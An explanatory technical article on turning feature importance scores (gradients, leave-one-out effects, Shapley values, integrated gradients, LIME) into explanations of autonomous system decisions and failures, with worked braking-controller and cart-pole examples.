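# Turning feature importance results into explanations of autonomous system behaviour

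## Decisions, trajectories and disturbances

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts without a person directing each move. Examples include driving software, delivery drones and aircraft collision-avoidance systems. In many such systems a neural network computes the actions, and an engineer cannot tell why it chose a particular action by inspecting its parameters. Feature importance methods are one way to address this. They score how much each input contributed to an output, and a person or program then puts the largest scores into words, such as "the car braked mainly because the gap to the vehicle ahead was short." Engineers apply much the same calculation to whole runs, scoring how much each gust or sensor error contributed to a crash.

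How much such a sentence can support depends on what the engineer varied and what they measured. Both are easiest to see in a small system.

### The control loop

A standard test case in control research is a cart that balances a pole. The cart slides along a rail with the pole hinged on top, and the pole falls unless the cart keeps moving to stay underneath. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the speed at which each is changing. At every time step, sensors measure these four numbers (the observation), a controller computes a push on the cart in newtons (the action), and the old state and the push together determine the next state.

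The policy is the rule inside the controller, often a neural network, that maps an observation to an action. Each input to the policy is a feature, so the cart-pole policy has four. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also describes states as sets of features, each with its own range of possible values. For a car, these features might include its speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A trajectory is the record of every state, observation and action in one run. The policy changes only if someone retrains it, but trajectories differ from run to run, partly because runs start from different states and partly because of disturbances.

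A disturbance is anything outside the policy's control that alters a run. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) added disturbances to the cart-pole at three points in the loop. An observation disturbance adds error to the four reported numbers, so the policy receives an incorrect state. An action disturbance adds a force where the motor drives the cart, so the cart gets a different push from the one the policy computed. A dynamics disturbance is a tap on the top of the pole, representing wind. The list would be longer for driving on a road, where the Stanford AI Lab's overview of safety validation includes the weather and the behaviour of other agents.

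Glossop and colleagues trained four policies without disturbances, each by a different form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical reward), and then raised the disturbances until the policies failed. An observation error that lasted two time steps had no significant effect on any of the four, even at very high magnitudes, but a shock of the same length to the pole or to the push made performance fall steeply. When the observation error rose and dropped in a sawtooth pattern throughout the run, performance soon went to zero. The size of a disturbance therefore does not reliably predict its effect, which also depends on where the disturbance enters and how long it lasts. An engineer who wants to know which disturbances mattered has to measure their effect on the outcome rather than infer it from the noise record.

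The notation in Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, makes the structure plain. They hold the system and its environment fixed, so that the sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ is the only thing that can change a run. A function $f$ then maps disturbances to states:

$$\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x}), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$$

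Both the policy and the physics are part of $f$. If the disturbance at step 10 changes, the state at step 11 changes, the policy computes a different push, and every later state may differ. Part of a disturbance's effect therefore comes from the policy's responses to it.

### Failure, and how close a run came to it

A run fails when its trajectory violates a specification, which is a written statement of what must or must not happen. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". They do this because ordinary prose can be read in different ways, and because a computer can evaluate a formula on a trajectory.

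The formula also yields a graded score, the robustness of the run. A large positive value means that the trajectory never came near a violation, a small positive value means that it came close, and a negative value means that it broke the rule and roughly by how much. For the cart, suppose the specification is that the pole must always stay within 0.2 radians of upright. With $\theta_t$ for the pole's angle at step $t$, the robustness is the margin at the worst moment of the run:

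$$\rho = \min_t \,(0.2 - |\theta_t|)$$

A run whose pole leaned at most 0.15 radians scores 0.05. A run that reached 0.26 scores −0.06 and is a failure. In the aircraft rule either kind of separation is enough for safety, so the formula takes the better of the two margins at each moment and then the worst moment of the flight:

$$\rho = \min_t \,\max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

Two aircraft that pass 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically have a margin of 30 feet at that moment. If the vertical distance is 80 feet instead, the margin is −20 feet.

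A graded score is useful for explanation because it shows partial effects that a yes-or-no outcome hides. If removing one sensor error raises the robustness from −0.06 to −0.01, the pole still counts as fallen, but that error contributed. However, Corso and colleagues point out that variables with large magnitudes can dominate the score, and that engineers may not know the ranges needed to rescale them.

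A different outcome measure would change which disturbances look important. Glossop and colleagues scored each time step near one when the cart and pole were close to their goal and near zero when they were far from it, then averaged the scores over the run. A single brief lurch to 0.19 radians barely changes that average, but it lowers the robustness to 0.01.

Here, "robustness" always means the score of a single run, but the word has other uses in this literature. Glossop and colleagues use it for a policy's ability to keep performing under disturbance. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, use "robustness region" for the connected set of states around a given state where the system would take the same action as in that state.

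### Three questions about the same run

Suppose the policy pushes the cart hard to the right at step 80 of a run with noisy sensors, and the pole falls at step 90. Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know why the system pushed right, why the run failed, or whether the policy is any good, and each question needs a different measurement. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers in nearly the same way, by whether a method explains one action, one sequence of interactions or the whole policy.

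| Question | What the engineer varies | What the engineer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system take this action? | Features of one observation, with the policy fixed | The change in the action |
| Why did this run fail? | Disturbances in one run, with a new simulation for each change | The change in the outcome, such as the robustness |
| How does the system behave in general? | Starting states and disturbances, over many runs | How often runs fail, or importance scores averaged over many states |

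To score the features behind the push at step 80, the engineer replaces the reported angle with a reference value such as zero, passes the altered observation through the policy and measures how much the push changes, then does the same for each of the other three features. If the angle scores highest, that result holds whether the reported angle was correct or mostly sensor error, because the calculation takes the policy's input as given. Elashkin and Grumberg also explain only one decision at a time, but instead of scoring features they search for the smallest change to the state that would have altered the action.

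Explaining the fall at step 90 requires a calculation that runs through the whole loop, because a policy often corrects at one step what went wrong at the step before. The cart-pole experiments suggest how much this calculation can differ from a feature score for a single action. A very large observation error lasting two steps must often have changed the push at those steps, and a feature score would have reflected that, but the runs were almost unaffected. A feature can therefore score highly for an action that made no difference to the outcome. Conversely, each push in a run may look sensible given its observation while small errors slowly accumulate and carry the cart to the end of its rail.

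Questions about a run can also cover the system's own decisions. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores each agent's action at each time step by its contribution to the final risk, relative to a baseline run that replaces every action with one experts had marked as safe. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) splits a financial agent's losses between the agent's decisions and faults in the surrounding infrastructure. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) treats every possible intervention, at any time and in any component, as a candidate cause of a fault. Like the scoring of sensor noise, these methods measure the outcome of a run rather than a policy's output at one moment.

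Neither kind of score describes the policy in general. In a test in *safe-control-gym* (2021), a software suite for comparing controllers, a cart-pole policy trained against adversaries that interfered with its pushes held up well when the testers added noise to the pushes, but less well when they changed the length of the pole. An engineer who had explained only the runs with noisy pushes would have had no sign of this weakness. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar objection to methods that explain one state at a time. These methods identify influential features but leave out the actions the system can be expected to take next, which a human supervisor needs to know to decide whether to trust it.

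### Where the practice comes from

Feature importance scores for single actions come from work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph or a loan application. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduced Shapley values in 2010 as a measure of variable importance for individual predictions. Shapley values are a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Two widely used methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), followed. These explanations are post hoc, meaning they explain the outputs of a finished model, and they don't require the model itself to be readable. Saulières describes how researchers applied both methods to reinforcement learning, using the features of a state in place of the classifier's inputs.

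Explanation methods designed for classifiers are easy to apply to a policy, but they do not account for how the policy's output changes its next input. Classifiers do not have this effect, since mislabelling one photograph does not change the next.

Scores for disturbances come out of simulation-based safety validation, where engineers look for failures before a system goes into use. Corso and colleagues describe three tasks. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its specification. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model of how disturbances occur in reality, which experts write down or fit to data. Failure probability estimation asks how often the system would fail if disturbances followed that model:

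$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big]$$

where $\psi$ is the specification and the expression in brackets equals one for a failed run and zero otherwise. Of the three, only this last task gives a direct answer to a question about behaviour in general, and the answer is only as good as the model of the disturbances.

Random trials rarely find a failure in a mature system, so the search needs guidance, often from a robustness score. An algorithm tries disturbances, keeps those that lower the score, and works down towards zero. The Stanford AI Lab describes a related search, guided by exploring unvisited states rather than by a score, that found collisions in an adaptive cruise control system. These collisions involved complicated movements by the car in front, which ordinary sampling would seldom have produced. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical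 Systems* (2025), a talk at the programming conference JuliaCon, uses the example of two aircraft on a collision course, where a run of unlucky observation errors can lead the controller to cause the crash it should prevent.

The search returns a list of numbers. If all three of the cart-pole's disturbance sites were active, the list would contain seven numbers per time step (four for the observation, one for the push, two for the tap), or 1,750 in a full run of 250 steps. Nobody can see from such a list what went wrong. The Stanford AI Lab counts interpreting failure modes as part of validation, alongside testing and performance evaluation, because engineers need to understand a flaw before they can fix it in the next version. In simulation, they can rerun the same failure with one disturbance removed, which investigators of a real crash cannot do. However, because an algorithm searched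 for the failure, it may be far from typical.

The two traditions are starting to be taught together. Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss include explainability in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook that they have offered as a free preview and that MIT Press plans to publish in November 2026. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book covers explainability late, after finding failures, estimating their probability and reachability analysis (which computes every state a system could get into), and before runtime monitoring. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* also lists explainability among its topics.

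### From the run to the reader

Explaining why the pole fell takes several stages, often carried out by different people or programs. Someone first chooses a run. Observation noise alone produces 360 separate errors over 90 time steps, and the engineer computes a score for each error or for groups of errors. Because 360 scores are too many to read, someone or a program selects some of them, perhaps the five highest or all those above a threshold. A template, an engineer or a language model turns the selection into a sentence, such as "The pole fell mainly because of errors in the angle reading between steps 70 and 80." A reader then draws a conclusion from that sentence.

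Mistakes can enter at any of these steps, and later steps do not correct them. A sentence may report the scores accurately even though the scores misdescribe the system, or it may rest on good scores but omit a disturbance that mattered only in combination with another. The largest inference often comes at the end, when a reader acts on the sentence. A reader who orders a better angle sensor because of that sentence is relying on a claim about future runs with different noise and starting positions, which none of the 360 scores measured.

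## What an importance score measures

Different formulas for a feature's importance score measure different things. One measures the effect of a tiny change in the feature, and another measures the effect of replacing the feature altogether. Two formulas can therefore rank the same features differently even when both are calculated correctly.

A braking controller with three inputs is small enough to work out by hand. A car is gaining on the vehicle ahead at a closing speed $v$, across a gap $g$. A constant deceleration of $v^2/(2g)$ would bring the closing speed to zero just as the gap ran out. The controller demands that much braking and, as a safety margin, multiplies it by 1.5 on a wet road:

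$$h(v, g, w) = \frac{v^2}{2g}\,(1 + 0.5\,w), \qquad w = 1 \text{ if wet},\; 0 \text{ if dry}$$

The car is 20 m behind and closing at 10 m/s on a wet road, so the braking demand is 3.75 m/s². The task is to work out how much the speed, the gap and the wet road each contributed to that demand.

### Gradients

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It describes how sensitive the controller is at this exact moment:

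$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial v} = \frac{1.5\,v}{g} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial g} = -\frac{1.5\,v^2}{2g^2} \approx -0.19$$

Raising the closing speed by 1 m/s would increase the demand by about 0.75 m/s², and widening the gap by 1 m would reduce it by about 0.19 m/s². The wet-road input has only two possible values, so it has no gradient in the ordinary sense.

The fourfold difference between the gradients for speed and gap depends on the units. It compares a change of one metre per second with a change of one metre, and nothing about the controller makes those two amounts equivalent, so it doesn't show that speed matters four times as much. If the engineer measured the gap in car lengths of 5 m, the gap's gradient would be −0.94 and the gap would rank first, although the car would brake exactly as before. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi,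 2019) includes, among the properties a good score should have, that neither a feature's units nor its zero point should affect its score. A temperature should therefore score the same in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value cancels the feature's units. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this product a reasonable starting point, because people who work with linear models routinely inspect coefficients multiplied by values. The product here is 7.5 for speed and −3.75 for the gap. These scores still depend on where each feature's zero is set. If the gap were measured from a sensor two metres behind the bumper, it would score about −4.1. The score for speed is also twice the entire demand.

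Gradients also fail where the output is flat. Suppose the controller caps its braking demand at 3 m/s², and a small change to any input in the current scene leaves the demand at the cap. Every gradient is then zero, even though the car is braking as hard as the controller allows. Sundararajan and colleagues show the same failure in a network with a single input, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 and then levels off. They propose a requirement, called sensitivity, that a feature must receive a nonzero score if two inputs differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. To apply it, the engineer needs a second input to compare with the actual one.

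### Leave-one-out effects

The second input is the reference, a scene that supplies a reference value for each feature. Take a town scene with a gap of 50 m, a closing speed of 5 m/s and a dry road, where the controller would demand 0.25 m/s². The leave-one-out effect of a feature is the change in the output when that feature alone goes to its reference value:

$$L_i = h(x) - h(x_{-i},\, x'_i)$$

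Here $x$ is the actual scene, $x'$ is the reference, and $x_{-i}$ stands for every feature except feature $i$. Setting the speed to 5 m/s lowers the demand to 0.94, so the speed has an effect of 2.81. The effects of the gap and the wet road are 2.25 and 1.25.

Each of these numbers is the correct answer to a "what if" question. If the road had been dry and nothing else had differed, the controller would have demanded 1.25 m/s² less. But the three effects add up to 6.31, while the demand in the actual scene is only 3.5 higher than in the reference scene. The inputs multiply one another, so much of the braking exists only because the speed was high and the gap was short at the same time. Removing either one removes that shared part, so the leave-one-out effects count it more than once. It would therefore be wrong to say that speed accounted for 2.81 of the 3.5.

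The opposite error occurs when features can substitute for each other. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a motion. If all three vote in favour, the motion still passes when any one of them withdraws, so every leave-one-out effect is zero, even though the motion would have failed without their votes.

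### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid both problems by also counting what a feature adds when other features are at their reference values. The method starts from the reference scene and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so the method repeats the procedure for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

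The calculation needs the controller's demand for every combination of actual and reference values. A set of features at their actual values is called a coalition, a term from game theory, where the members are players. Three features form eight coalitions. The table below also gives the demands for another reference, a motorway scene with a gap of 100 m, a closing speed of 8 m/s and a dry road.

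| Features at their actual values | Demand, rest from the town scene | Demand, rest from the motorway scene |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gap | 0.63 | 1.60 |
| Speed | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Wet road | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gap and speed | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Gap and wet road | 0.94 | 2.40 |
| Speed and wet road | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| All three | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Measured against the town scene, speed adds 0.75 in the two of the six orders where it comes first. It adds 1.875 in the order where it follows only the gap, 1.125 in the order where it follows only the wet road, and 2.81, its leave-one-out effect, in the two orders where it comes last. The average over the six orders is 1.69. The same procedure gives 1.22 for the gap and 0.59 for the wet road, and the three averages add up to 3.5.

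Writing $h_S$ for the output when the features in coalition $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their reference values, the general formula for $n$ features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(h_{S \cup \{i\}} - h_S\big)$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

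- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output.
- Symmetry: two features that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Nullity: a feature that never changes the output, such as the colour of the car, scores zero.
- Linearity: if a controller's output is a weighted sum of two other controllers' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

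None of the four is very demanding alone. An equal split of the 3.5 into three parts would satisfy every axiom except nullity.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that this proof, often cited as the reason to prefer Shapley values, starts from a finished table of coalition values, which engineers can fill in many ways. They found that different published methods, all correctly called Shapley values, give very different scores for the same model and input. The braking table has two columns of demands, and each column has its own unique Shapley values. For the version used here, which takes absent features from a single reference scene, Sundararajan and Najmi give a uniqueness result that covers the model itself. It requires, among other things, that the scores do not depend on units. The braking scores meet that requirement because converting every speed to km/h changes nothing in the table.

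Against the motorway scene, the Shapley values are 2.08 for the gap, 0.71 for speed and 0.65 for the wet road. The gap now ranks first, and speed has dropped from first place to barely above the wet road. In a controller that multiplies the effects of its features, the feature with the largest factor always has the largest Shapley value. Going from the town scene to the actual scene doubles the speed, which multiplies the demand by 4, while the shorter gap multiplies it by 2.5 and the wet road by 1.5. Going from the motorway scene, the speed rises only from 8 to 10 m/s, which multiplies the demand by about 1.6, but the gap shrinks to a fifth, which multiplies it by 5.

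An explanation like "the car braked hard mainly because it was closing fast" has no definite meaning unless it's clear what the scene is being compared with. That explanation can be accurate if the comparison is with slow traffic in town, and "the car braked hard mainly because the gap was short" can be accurate for the same moment if the comparison is with ordinary motorway driving.

### Integrated gradients

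A gradient describes the controller only at the actual scene. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed measuring it all the way from the reference to the actual scene instead. Their method, integrated gradients, moves every feature from its reference value to its actual value together, along a straight line, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

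At $\alpha = 0$ the car is in the reference scene, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is in the actual one. Halfway between the town scene and the actual scene, the car has a gap of 35 m, a closing speed of 7.5 m/s and a half-wet road. The formula for $h$ accepts a half-wet road, although the controller would never receive one as input. With the town scene as the reference, the scores are 1.58 for speed, 1.43 for the gap and 0.49 for the wet road. They add up to 3.5, as the Shapley values do, and they stay the same if the engineer changes units. They also solve the problem of the capped controller, because most of the line lies below the cap.

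Shapley values switch each feature in a single jump and average the effect over all orders, while integrated gradients move all the features gradually and together. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that if an engineer cuts each feature's change into small steps and computes Shapley values for the steps, each feature's total approaches its integrated gradients score as the steps shrink.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree widely. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3 in the actual case and both 0 in the reference. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that equals 1, because it is the smaller input all along the straight line from the reference to the actual case. Shapley values give each input half. The same question arises for a car that obeys the lower of two speed limits. It is hard to settle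 whether the higher limit deserves any credit for the car's speed, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice somewhat subjective.

They also argued from axioms that the straight line is the natural route. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers four replacement sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. As with Shapley values, the result supports the formula once someone has chosen a reference but doesn't help them choose one.

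In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that using 20 to 300 points along the line usually brings the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and to use more points if they don't.

### LIME's local linear fit

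LIME takes a different approach and replaces the controller with a simpler one. It generates many altered versions of the actual input, records the controller's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. The coefficients of that formula are the scores:

$$\min_{b,\,\beta}\; \sum_{z} k(x, z)\,\Big(h(z) - b - \sum_i \beta_i z_i\Big)^2$$

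Here $z$ is an altered input, $k(x,z)$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant and $\beta_i$ is the score of feature $i$. LIME also penalises long formulas so that a person has only a few features to read. The fitted formula is a surrogate model that holds only near one input.

The scores depend on how the engineer alters the input. If the changes to the numbers are small, the coefficients are close to the gradients and depend on units in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the altered inputs may all stay in a region where the model's output is flat, so the fit can miss a feature for the same reason a gradient does.

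The other option is to switch features between their actual and reference values, with $z_i$ equal to one or zero. The fit then uses the eight demands in the table. If the weight halves for each feature switched to the town scene, the coefficients are 2.00 for speed, 1.50 for the gap and 0.75 for the wet road. Their sum, 4.25, does not equal any observed difference between outputs. If the weights fall much more steeply, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out effects.

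Beechey and Şimşek (2025) explain in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that, with a particular choice of weights, Shapley values are the coefficients of a linear fit that must exactly reproduce the outputs for no features and for all features. With three features, the six coalitions in between all have equal weight. LIME and Shapley values can therefore be computed from the same eight outputs and differ only in how closely the fit must match each one.

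The next table collects the scores that use a reference. Totals come from unrounded figures.

| Score | Town scene: speed, gap, wet | Total | Motorway scene: speed, gap, wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 2.81, 2.25, 1.25 | 6.31 | 1.35, 3.00, 1.25 | 5.60 |
| Linear fit, weight halved per feature | 2.00, 1.50, 0.75 | 4.25 | 0.88, 2.35, 0.81 | 4.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.58, 1.43, 0.49 | 3.50 | 0.49, 2.50, 0.43 | 3.43 |
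| Shapley value | 1.69, 1.22, 0.59 | 3.50 | 0.71, 2.08, 0.65 | 3.43 |

For this controller, the choice of reference matters more than the choice of method. All four methods rank speed first when the reference is the town scene and the gap first when it is the motorway scene. They agree partly because the controller has a simple form, and the example of the smaller of two inputs shows that their results can differ.

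### Choosing a reference

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) observes that most research has addressed how to compute Shapley values and comparatively little has addressed how to choose the reference, although that choice determines how people should interpret the scores.

Zero is a common default. It works for the cart-pole's angle, where zero means upright, but the braking controller cannot compute a demand at a gap of zero. Even when a model accepts zeros, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that they can produce counterintuitive scores, because the meaning of zero can depend on an arbitrary choice of encoding.

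A single realistic scene is easier to interpret, but *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) criticises using one because the choice can be arbitrary. It prefers the model's average output as the starting point, so the engineer compares the actual scene with a whole record of driving. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that a score against a set of reference scenes is the average of the scores against each scene. If the record held the town and motorway scenes in equal numbers, the gap would score 1.65, speed 1.20 and the wet road 0.62. The average is less arbitrary, but it does not show that speed ranked first in half of the comparisons.

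Computing an average of this kind requires a method for filling in the absent features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ones: drawing their values at random from the data, drawing them from cases that match the features kept, or generating them from a causal model of how the features affect one another. When features are correlated, the results can differ sharply, and some methods assign importance to a feature the policy does not use.

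The best reference often depends on the purpose of the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss a person refused a loan, who can do something about a missing diploma but not about their age. If the reference has the applicant's age, age scores zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* adds that when a decision depends on a threshold, the model's output at the reference should also be meaningful. Suppose an engineer wants to know why a car flashed its hazard lights, which come on above 3 m/s². A scene with a gap of 25 m, a closing speed of 10 m/s and a wet road has a demand of exactly 3 m/s². Against that reference, the gap gets the whole excess of 0.75 m/s². Speed and the wet road score zero because they are the same in both scenes, so their scores don't show that the controller ignored them.

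### Scores for the return instead of the action

All the scores so far divide up an action. An engineer may care more about what the action achieved. Reinforcement learning measures achievement by the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

$R$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Because chance can affect a run, researchers use the expected return, which is the average return over all the ways the run could go.

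For the braking controller, suppose the car holds its first demand until the closing speed reaches zero, and the return is 1 if it avoids a collision and 0 if it does not. Any demand of at least 2.5 m/s² avoids the collision. In the table, only the coalition of gap and speed and the coalition of all three features reach that level, whichever reference supplies the missing values. The Shapley values for the return are therefore one half for the gap, one half for speed and zero for the wet road. The wet road raised the braking by half but did not affect whether the car crashed. Changing the reference, which reversed the ranking for the action, leaves these values the same.

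That stability is partly luck. If the closing speed in the motorway scene were 8.5 m/s instead of 8, the demand for gap and wet road together would be 2.71, enough to avoid the collision. The scores would jump to two thirds for the gap and one sixth each for speed and the wet road. With a graded outcome, such as the distance left when the closing speed reaches zero, the scores would not jump this way.

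Importance scores can also be confusing for policies trained by reinforcement learning, because many of these policies come with a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. Several research groups had applied SHAP to value functions to explain their systems, but Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that the resulting scores describe neither the system's behaviour nor its performance. In one of their examples, an agent moves on a small grid where the best move from every square is north. In the starting row, the agent's y-coordinate gets a score of −0.5 for the value function, because the predicted return there is 8 and the average over the grid is 8.5. Knowing the coordinate helps an observer predict the return, but the agent would go north and collect 8 whether or not it could see the coordinate.

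Their 2025 paper, which extends this work, therefore computes three separate scores for a state $s$. All use the Shapley formula, and they differ in the value given to a coalition $C$ of known features:

- For behaviour, the value is the probability of the chosen action, averaged over the states that match $s$ on the features in $C$. Each state counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it.
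- For the outcome, the value is the expected return if the policy acts on those averaged probabilities whenever it is in $s$, and acts normally in every other state.
- For the prediction, the value is the estimated return, averaged over the matching states in the same way.

A car that follows road signs illustrates all three. Each sign shows a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and gives 10 miles, and at the second it points left and gives 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 on arrival. Either turn at the first junction leads to the destination by an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second ends the run. Beechey and colleagues obtain these Shapley values:

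| Quantity explained | First junction: direction, distance | Second junction: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Expected return | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

With no information, the car turns right half the time, its average over the two junctions. The sign raises the probability of the correct turn from 0.5 to 1, and its two features share this increase. At the first junction the increase brings no benefit, because a random turn would also have led to a return of 8. At the second junction a random turn has an expected return of 4 and the correct turn a return of 9, so the features share the 5-point difference. The scores for the predicted return are negative at the first junction only because the destination is still far away. An engineer would be wrong to call the first sign important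 to the car's success on the basis of its score for the action.

The equal shares for direction and distance depend on an assumption about what the car does when one of them is missing. Each direction always appears with the same distance, so either one identifies the junction, and the averaging method treats both as informative. If the car ignores distance and turns at random when it cannot see the direction, direction gets the full 0.5 for the action at both junctions and the full 5 points for the return at the second. The observed turns are the same in both cases. An engineer therefore has to decide what a policy would do with part of its input missing before computing any of these scores, even though that situation may never occur.

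The same feature can also score positively for one quantity and negatively for another. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent must find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The code is AB, the agent guesses AA, and it learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue scores positively for the next guess and for its expected return, because it narrows the possibilities to AB and BA. It scores negatively for the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code. The scores also differ in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. If the agent also plays perfectly, every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and every square scores zero for it. But the opponent's two marks in a row score highest for the expected return, because the agent would lose if it failed to see and block them.

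A score for the return still has a limited scope, because the calculation hides a feature only in the state being examined. It measures the worth of a road sign at that junction, not what the car would lose if its camera failed for the whole journey. Scoring events spread over many time steps requires a different set of players.

An engineer also can't get a general ranking of features simply by averaging their scores across states. Beechey and colleagues prove that if each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it, every feature's average score is exactly zero, both for an action and for the predicted return. The scores measure departures from the policy's own average, so the positive and negative ones cancel. In the junction table, for example, each feature's predicted-return scores of −0.25 and 0.25 cancel. Average scores for the expected return need not be zero, but Beechey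 and colleagues leave open what they would mean.

Exact calculation is feasible only for small problems. Three features form eight coalitions, but twenty form more than a million, and each coalition value is itself an average over states. Beechey and colleagues describe a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states as near the feasible limit, and they estimated its returns by simulation. Explaining the return requires the value of a slightly different policy for every combination of state and coalition. Beechey and Şimşek therefore train neural networks to predict both the coalition values and the final scores, then adjust the scores so that they add up to the correct total. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network would give exact Shapley values if training reached the best possible solution. In practice, training is not guaranteed to reach that solution, and the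 scores for individual features can be wrong even when their total is correct.

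## Ranking the disturbances behind a failure

The formulas that score the inputs to one decision also work for the disturbances in a failed run, but they require more computation. Each coalition value takes a new simulation, in which the policy acts on whatever it now observes, rather than the single pass through the policy needed for one action.

### Attribution by replay

Suppose the angle sensor on the cart-pole makes one error at each of 40 time steps, and the pole leans to 0.26 radians, which gives the run a robustness of −0.06. Attribution by replay then has four steps:

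1. Record the starting state, every disturbance and the seeds of any random number generators. A replay with nothing changed should reproduce the fall exactly. If it doesn't, the engineer can't separate a disturbance's effect from the simulator's own variation.
2. Choose a reference value for each disturbance.
3. Run the simulation again with some disturbances at their recorded values and the rest at their reference values, leaving the policy free to act.
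4. Compare the robustness of these replays.

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the recorded disturbances, $\mathbf{x}'$ for the reference ones and $S$ for the set that keeps its recorded values. The value of $S$ is the robustness that those disturbances cost the run:

$$v(S) = \rho(\mathbf{x}') - \rho(\mathbf{x}_S,\, \mathbf{x}'_{-S})$$

A positive value means that the error lowers the robustness. If removing only the error at step 12 raises the robustness from −0.06 to −0.01, that error has a leave-one-out effect of 0.05. Its Shapley value is the average drop in robustness it causes when it is switched on, taken over every order in which the 40 errors could be switched on.

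The choice of reference matters as much for disturbances as it did for features. Setting a sensor error to zero compares the run with one in which the sensor was perfect at that step. For wind, zero means calm air, which may be the wrong comparison on a coast where the wind averages 3 m/s. Using the mean instead leaves the steady wind in place and scores only the gusts. An engineer can also resample, drawing new values from the noise model many times and averaging the results. The score then measures how much worse the recorded disturbance was than an ordinary one, but every subset needs many replays instead of one.

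A disturbance's score includes the policy's response to it, because the policy stays free to act. For example, suppose a vehicle is approaching a narrow gate, and its policy corrects half of the current offset at each step. A gust pushes the vehicle 8 cm to the right. The policy corrects 4, 2 and 1 cm over the next three steps, so the vehicle passes the gate 1 cm off centre. In a replay without the gust, the vehicle passes through the centre, so the gust's effect at the gate is 1 cm. If the policy corrected only a tenth of the offset at each step, the same gust would have an effect of 5.8 cm. An engineer who changes the policy therefore needs to recompute the scores, even if the weather is identical.

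Repeating the recorded steering in the replay would give yet another answer. Without the gust, the recorded corrections would carry the vehicle 7 cm to the left, so the gust would appear to have moved it by 8 cm. That figure measures the push itself and does little to explain why a vehicle with this controller missed or cleared the gate.

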